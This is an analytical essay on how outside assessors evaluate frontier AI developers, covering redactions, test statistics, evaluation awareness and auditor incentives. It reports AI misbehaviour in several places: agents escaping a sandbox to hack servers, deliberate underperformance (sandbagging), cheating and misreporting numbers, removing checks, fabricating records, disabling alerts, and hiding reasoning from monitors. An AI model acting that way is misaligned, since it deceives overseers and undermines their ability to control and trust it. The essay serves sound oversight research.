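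METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. It thought several other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR was right to give these polls little weight, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still have to wait a week for the result.

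Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so METR could not have settled the question by learning everything they knew.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power, and saw no significant obstacle. But it was not confident, because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. A shorter visit might have left METR with one of the views it later abandoned.

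### What readers could no longer check

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had to summarise even its description of the data, and it found some of the cuts hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

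| Question | METR's answer | What readers could examine | What they could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | The benchmark index and different ways of fitting it | Further evidence that strengthened METR's belief in the figure |
| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Some interviews, the polls and the timing | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
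| Will progress soon meet an obstacle? | None seen for 12 months, with low confidence | The conclusion | The analysis of possible obstacles |

These redactions affected the debate that followed. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, he argued, the index shows progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. Both points are reasonable, and a reader without the redacted evidence can't decide between them. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced by it. However, public data can't show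 how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it should for a question this serious. METR has criticised Anthropic in print several times, and according to thezvi its team had not expected to find much acceleration. These are reasons to believe that METR reported its views honestly, but it could still have misread the evidence.

Some redactions do less damage. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what was noted in the report. METR also received unredacted versions of Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage when it reviewed them in 2025 and March 2026. An assessor who sees the full text can tell readers whether the company's redactions make its argument look stronger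 than it is. In November, the company redacted METR's own evidence, and nobody else could make that check for METR's readers.

### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of two Anthropic risk reports show more clearly what an outsider can correct. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the survey too small and its questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which is roughly what METR found at the company later that year.

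METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it also had the results of its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. However, the report relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not consider whether the company was right to leave it out.

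During its eleven weeks at the company, METR examined the August report's section on automated research. This time it could compare the public report with a private version.

Anthropic has a threshold for when AI doubles the pace of its progress, to two years of progress in one. The public report acknowledged that AI had sped up progress substantially, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using the private figures, METR calculated a value of 1.97 for one of the main indicators.

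The figure was 1.97, so "not yet by a factor of 2" was true, but a reader could easily have imagined 1.3. A reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom would have correctly assumed that it was just under two. Few people read company reports that way, and anyone who always did would be wrong about companies that were vague because they didn't know.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

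Soon afterwards, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from its next models. It had planned to have much stronger protection against theft of its models, and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, by the time it crossed the threshold. The difference between "less than two" and "about two" therefore affected which measures the company should already have had in place.

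### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Assessors inside a company depend on employees who know where to look and are willing to talk. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised doubts about how safe it was for employees to talk.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. About a month after METR published its findings, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been its main technical contact for METR, and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

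The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally and without details, that he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the dismissals signalled to other employees that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

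On 8 October the three dismissed researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they feared that the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. They also said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

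OpenAI gave a very different account in a statement the next day, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full. Its research leaders said that an investigation had found clear violations of the company's policies on sensitive information. They said there had been a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers' letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. They did not say what the further breach was, explaining that the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also said that OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and remained committed to having them work inside the company.

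Thezvi observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to be sure. The Grossman and Milgrom argument, which would treat OpenAI's silence about the details as an admission, doesn't apply neatly because an employer may have legal reasons to keep quiet or may want to protect other employees. The researchers may also not know everything the investigation found.

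The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to assessors, whichever account is right. Even if the researchers did break the rules, their colleagues still don't know exactly what they did, so cautious employees will hold back even information they are allowed to share. An agreement with an assessor should therefore say in writing what employees may share and protect those who make an honest mistake. Otherwise, a company could formally grant generous access while the people who understand its systems say as little as possible.

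### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Anthropic defended its redactions mainly on safety grounds. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and so worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

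Safety is a serious reason to redact. If a particular way of using AI really does double the pace of research, publishing it could spread the acceleration to companies that take fewer precautions. But readers can't easily judge how much this reason applies to each redaction, because a detail that would help a rival may also embarrass the company or hurt its sales. They are in a similar position to the customers in Dye's model, who can't tell whether a firm has bad news or no news.

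There is some evidence against the cynical interpretation. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, yet it allowed METR to publish unfavourable conclusions that contradicted its own August report. The redactions hid the grounds for those conclusions but not the conclusions themselves.

Sharing secrets with assessors also carries a security risk. METR reported two incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes nothing sensitive was reached in either incident. Still, an assessor that holds secrets from several developers is an attractive target, and it may have fewer security staff than any of them.

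Secrecy prevents others from correcting the assessor. METR revised its own view several times as it learned more, so another group of experts might well notice something it missed. Legislators have no more access than other readers. In late November the chair of the British House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. METR, a private nonprofit that Anthropic had invited in, therefore knew more about a matter of public safety than the elected committee examining it.

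Thezvi suggests that the US Congress should use its legal powers to get the full report. A less confrontational option would be for a second team, perhaps from a public body with secure premises, to read the same evidence and publish only whether and where it disagreed with METR. Anthropic would give up little secrecy, because only a few more people would see the information and none of them would be rivals. Companies could also agree to release redacted material after a fixed period. A research method that gives a company an advantage in November may be common knowledge a year later. Readers could then learn whether METR had been right, though too late to act on its warning.

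## Whether present tests can support anyone's verdict

An assessor who has read every redacted page still has to decide what the test results mean. Even in the most favourable case, where a system never fails a safety test in thousands of runs, the result proves less than most people would expect, whether a developer, an outside assessor or a public tester ran the test.

### How much a clean result proves

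Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. To find the failure rate that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

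p ≈ 3/n

If a system goes through n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

Ten thousand clean trials therefore give an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. If people use the system 100 million times a day, that rate would mean about 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test can't show this. A failure that happens once in a million uses would occur about 100 times a day, and 10,000 trials would miss it 99% of the time.

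| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible in 100 million uses | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 | 37% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 5% |

Three million trials are feasible if each is a short question that a program can mark, but not if each requires an agent to work for hours in a simulated office. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical evaluation of about 1,000 runs, which takes at least one or two weeks. METR estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. It doesn't report a 99% figure, because that would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Even a system that worked 99% of the time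 would fail a million times a day in the example above.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often run the same task several times, and the repeats may add little information. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a tester reaches 10,000 trials by running 200 scenarios 50 times each. If every scenario always comes out the same way, the tester effectively has 200 trials, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%.

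Most importantly, the test cases must be a random sample of real use. A tester who invents the prompts gets a bound only for prompts like those, and users may ask for something different. Attackers are a harder problem, because they look for the rare input that works and then use it repeatedly. Even a perfect sample of ordinary use therefore gives no bound on what they can do.

Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) recounts how, in November 2026, a researcher tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating on programming tasks. The results looked almost unbelievably honest, and the few runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked like grader errors. On closer inspection, the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A hurried tester might have recorded those runs as clean.

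### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its test results do not reliably show how it will behave in real use, and running more trials of the same kind does not fix this.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model which was which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones.

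These scores may overstate the problem, since a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the possibility otherwise. More realistic tests can also help, and models had trouble telling the British imitation of Claude Code from the real product. But that imitation took skilled people a lot of work and covered only one product, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

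The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that models' behaviour changed little when they mentioned being in a test. Peralice found a large change in Fable 5.2, which cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work, and calls the results very tentative.

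OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six heeded warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. People usually fear the reverse, that a model will behave better during a test than in real use. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 23% of the real ones.

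Scores seem to depend heavily on what a model guesses is being tested. When models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they passed 61% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they passed 23% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases matched real sessions only approximately, and there were only six models. Still, a tester can't correct for evaluation awareness by lowering every score a little, because the error can go either way. OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models.

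To detect evaluation awareness, Anthropic has an AI investigator examine a model's internal activity during an audit. Another model then judges whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) notes that this happened in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the model's behaviour changed as a result. Without a fuller estimate, readers don't know how much less to trust the audit.

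### The Volkswagen comparison

From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. The emission controls worked fully during the test and much less on the road. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

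Outsiders had exposed the difference by measuring cars on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a nonprofit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in ordinary cars and drove them around California. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The researchers did not know why. State and federal regulators investigated for more than a year, and Volkswagen admitted what it had done after the regulators refused to approve its next models.

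The same approach works for AI, and Hsu and Arnesen's study is close to a road test. But while the West Virginia researchers could get a car themselves, an outsider can't repeat the OpenAI study without the developer's records of how people use its agents. Customers have good reasons not to want those records shared.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software, so investigators could find the code and the people responsible. As far as anyone knows, nobody at an AI company writes instructions for recognising tests, and the ability seems to grow as models become more capable. The West Virginia team also knew which gas to measure and what the legal limit was. Someone searching for an unknown failure mode knows neither what to measure nor what limit to apply, and could compare a lot of test behaviour with real behaviour without noticing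 the difference that matters.

### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

A test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt doesn't show that the ability is missing. The tester may have worded the request badly, supplied poor tools or stopped the model too soon. Before its main test, METR tries each model on a smaller set of tasks to find suitable software and fix failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards, it checks whether the model had enough room to finish.

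Small choices in how a test is designed can greatly change its result. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked models whether a transcript came from a test, and found that questions that worked very well for one model could leave another doing little better than guessing. A tester who used the same questions for every model would have greatly underestimated how aware some of them were of tests.

Retraining can reveal still more. In April 2026, METR's *Notes* reported an experiment on whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model that can do so may be able to hide its plans from people who read that reasoning. Four models followed instructions about their reasoning only 2.9% of the time on average. After a small amount of training on similar instructions, the figure rose to 8.8% on tasks unlike the training ones, which is still low but three times the earlier rate. An outsider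 can run this kind of test only if the developer allows retraining.

A model may also score low on a test on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test. A hidden note said that high-scoring models would be deleted. O3 worked out the correct answers but deliberately failed. The experiment shows that a model can score low on questions it can answer correctly, but the note was contrived, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary tests.

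### Tests that measure something else

Tests often measure less than their names suggest. SWE-bench Verified is a popular test of whether AI can fix problems in real software, and it counts a fix as successful if the changed program passes certain automatic checks. In March 2026 METR reported that the people who maintain the software would have rejected roughly half of the passing fixes by recent AI agents. Passing the checks is related to good engineering, but it is easier.

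METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that on tasks with checkable answers, the best public models succeeded half the time at work that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports weaker results for research work inside the company. In October 2026, agents working alone completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

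Part of this gap is a matter of definition. METR times people who are new to a task and therefore slow, and it chooses self-contained tasks with clear instructions, whereas OpenAI's researchers work on large projects with a lot of history. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of human testers make METR's measure almost worthless. That seems too harsh, because a consistent test can reveal a trend even if its units are misleading. But METR's graph isn't a reliable guide to what a model could do inside a real company.

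Tests can overestimate what a model does in practice and underestimate what it could do with better prompting or retraining. Underestimating is more dangerous for abilities such as helping with a weapon, because attackers may have more time than testers had to bring them out.

### Tests that models outgrow

A good test can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described even its newly enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's limit lay between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). On 8 May METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

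METR then built harder tasks, which made the 27-hour estimate possible. Kinniment and colleagues found that the length of task models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to manage even tasks ten times as long as they can handle today in only about a year. Harder tasks are slow to build because someone has to estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and for many tasks METR pays people to try them.

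AI has been little help in designing tests. METR asked models to invent new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding what to look for therefore still depends on a few experts.

Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote in their international report that reliable safety testing before deployment "has become harder to conduct", partly because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them (quoted in Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*). Later measurements mostly support this.

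### What weak tests mean for each candidate

Developers have an advantage when tests are weak because they can replace them quickly. OpenAI gives AI auditors a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch the model and try again. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that got in their way, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. When an auditor reveals a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company builds a new test to cover it. A developer can do all this without negotiating for access. But it can also replace an awkward test with an easier one, and outsiders may not notice.

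The case for outside assessors is that they use different methods and are less attached to the results. For example, the teams that uncovered a model's hidden aim had not trained it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it disagreed with the company about its tests. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it pointed to minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Redwood Research argues that developers present assessments like these as more reliable than they are.

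Better ways to detect evaluation awareness would help every developer and assessor, so each has a reason to let somebody else pay for them. A public body can fund this research and publish it for everyone to use. *EvalDetectBench* is a small example, since two of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute and the team released its software and data. A public body can also wait several years for a result, which is difficult for a company preparing its next release.

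None of this helps anyone certify that a model is safe, and a yes-or-no certificate leaves no room to explain doubts as a report can. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable. This was the right decision, but a licensed verifier who had to sign a form by a deadline might have found it harder to make.

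### Whether to set standards now

Some people conclude that governments should wait for better tests before setting any standard, because an early one would lock in bad tests. METR's experience supports this view. If a law passed in February 2026 had named METR's tasks as the official measure, by May it would have required a measurement that METR itself called unreliable. Rules written more quickly would also struggle. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write its main rules, and at the present rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would roughly triple in that time.

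The opposite worry is that waiting leaves no standard. Each company then chooses its own tests and decides what counts as passing, so nobody can compare the results. Waiting also makes sense only if the tests are likely to catch up, and in 2026 models improved faster than the tests did. Thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's latest models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests. If the models are better at recognising tests and the situations they face are becoming harder, an unchanged score may mean that safety is getting worse. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". As Pascal's Chatbot Q&As explains, governments that act too early may lock in bad measures, while those that act too late let preventable harm happen.

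Both worries are justified, but they concern different parts of a standard. Specific tasks and scores go out of date quickly, while the information testers should report changes much more slowly. A rule could require developers to disclose how much effort testers put into bringing out dangerous abilities, how easily the model recognised the tests, and how its behaviour in tests compared with its behaviour in real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing awareness scores beside safety results, and cheema wants companies to estimate how awareness affects behaviour too.

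If a reporting rule counted only how often a model mentions that it is being tested, companies might train their models not to mention it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they may still be aware of them. The rule would also need to require measurements that don't depend on what the model mentions unprompted, such as direct questions or examination of its internal activity.

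Reporting rules don't require a company to stop. A government needs a threshold to do that, and any threshold it sets now will rest on imperfect tests. It could give each threshold an expiry date, so that officials have to defend or replace it within, say, a year. This would be a nuisance for everyone involved, and a government that missed the date would have no threshold. It still seems better than a permanent threshold based on tests that may be outdated in six months.

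### Evidence that doesn't depend on testing the model

Some useful evidence comes from watching the company and its products. Incident records show what happened when people used a system for real work. For example, OpenAI disclosed a failure that a tester would have struggled to imagine, in which an agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts.

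A long period without incidents can also be stronger evidence than a test. METR said that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model used 100 million times a day gets 700 million real trials in a week. If every catastrophic failure would come to light, a week without one puts the rate of such failures below about 4 in a billion uses, by the rule of three.

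A stolen password or a subtly sabotaged experiment may go unnoticed for months, and monitors can miss problems too. According to OpenAI, when a safeguard blocks an action, no one learns what the model would have done next. Evidence from actual use also comes only after release, when it may be too late, and is a poor guide to what will happen once the model gets new tools or users.

Staff interviews can reveal how a company really tests its models. An assessor can ask which tests staff dropped, how long they spent trying to bring out a dangerous ability, and who could have stopped the release. Models can't spoil this evidence by recognising a test, though staff may exaggerate or be mistaken. The Indian Express notes that the twelvefold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported to METR was double the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. A twelvefold gain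 is hard to believe, but if staff exaggerated by about the same amount both times, the doubling still suggests a real increase.

Internal records help an assessor check such answers. Computing logs can show whether a test ran for an hour or a week, and minutes can show whether managers saw a worrying result before approving a release. But records and interviews can't reveal what nobody at the company measured or noticed, such as the gap in Anthropic's contractor platforms.

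## Whether it matters who chooses and pays the assessor

Weak tests leave a lot to the assessor's judgement. One honest assessor may blame a faulty grader for an odd transcript that another would report as a warning sign. A company that chooses its assessors, pays them and decides whether to hire them again can influence these judgements without asking for a particular finding.

Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that an assessor makes a profit of $200,000 each time it assesses a certain company. If its findings are mild, there is a 90% chance each year that the company will hire it again. If they are harsh, the chance is 60%. When the chance of renewal is r, and the relationship ends the first time the company doesn't renew, the assessor can expect r ÷ (1 − r) further assessments:

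mild: 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

harsh: 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5

A mild assessor therefore gets 7.5 more assessments than a harsh one, worth $1.5 million. This incentive exists even if nobody at the company mentions it, and a manager who drops the harsh assessor may sincerely believe that its work was poor.

Letting a company choose its assessor can distort the result even if payment influences none of the assessors. Suppose each honest assessor independently has a 30% chance of judging a borderline system acceptable. A company that consults five of them before hiring one has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of finding at least one who would approve it.

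A company can influence its assessor through fees, future access or ties to the assessor's staff. Future access matters even to an assessor that charges nothing, because without access it can't study the company's systems. Staff may have worked for the company, own its shares or hope for a job there.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the assessor comes from Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

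Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the ordinary system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in its air and waste water, and report to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years running, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

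The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
- A central fund paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover proper measurements and a small profit.
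- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for fine particles in the air, but 59% exceeded it in the repeated readings. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

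The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new system, as auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the reduction was in waste water, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The 0.21 figure depends partly on extremely high readings from a few old-system plants. Duflo and colleagues think these readings were genuine, but capping them lowers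 the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts support one another. An auditor whose work wasn't rechecked could accept higher pay and keep reporting as before. Without random assignment, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. And random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring pollution.

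### Why the result only partly transfers

Pollution has an agreed measurement that someone else can repeat. When an auditor reports 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and a college finds 300 ten days later, the auditor has to explain the difference. Two teams testing an AI system may disagree for honest reasons, such as using different prompts or tools, or because the company changed the system between the tests. There is also no correct reading for an unknown failure, so an assessor's bonus cannot depend on matching one.

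A rougher repeat check is to have two teams search the same version of a system without sharing results. If team A finds 20 failure modes and team B finds 15, of which 5 are also on A's list, then A caught a third of what B found. If A caught a third of all the failure modes, there are about 60, and the two teams together have found only 30. This probably underestimates the total, because both teams will tend to find the obvious failures. Still, an assessor that keeps missing most of what other teams find is either unskilled or not trying very hard, and a regulator would want to know in either case.

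Gujarat also had many auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year. Only a few organisations can assess the most advanced AI systems, and some specialise in a single kind of risk, so choosing among them at random could assign a biological weapons assessment to one that lacks the expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn how a client works. That seems sensible for AI, although an assessor who stays for years may come to think like the company.

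### Bond ratings and hiring software

Credit ratings resemble AI assessments more closely, because a rating is a judgement about the future that may take years to prove wrong. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, warns that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the rating business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could effectively shop for the rating they wanted.

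Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that support this concern. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied how a single agency rated bundles of debt. Its internal surveillance team judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the difference between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Neither study provides direct evidence of an issuer shopping for a better rating, but both are consistent with the prospect of business influencing ratings.

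In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency paid in advance doesn't lose that fee if the issuer dislikes the rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency.

Reputation can help keep assessors accurate, but it isn't always enough. A rating from an agency known to be lenient is worth little, and even in Gujarat, auditors with a reputation for accuracy seem to have charged somewhat more. But reputation didn't keep ratings reliable in the rating business, even though that market had a few large firms and reputation should matter most in such markets.

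Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that screen job candidates with certain software to hire an independent auditor every year to test it for racial and gender bias, and to publish the results. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticized an earlier proposal for such audits for not explaining how the auditor would be chosen or vetted.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers software only if the software plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers largely judge that for themselves. Others may have commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. In nearly all the published audits, the software selected each group at least 80% as often as the most favoured group, a common rule of thumb for fair hiring. But if employers hold back bad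 results, the published audits will look good even if every auditor is honest.

The city wasn't checking the audits very carefully either. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller. The city department responsible for the law had examined 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

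### How AI assessors get money and access

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV. It can afford to do this because it has raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, as it announced in August 2026. But it accepts free access to models from developers, along with free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for model use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations, so losing them would cause it some inconvenience. It has still published criticisms of Anthropic, which suggests that this risk hasn't made it timid.

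Assessors funded by donations face questions about their donors. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve assessment and research organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the forum's members depend on billionaires and foundations with ties to the AI industry, and that staff move among companies, funders and assessors. The head of one member organisation, for example, was a policy adviser at OpenAI and then ran a philanthropy's AI programme.

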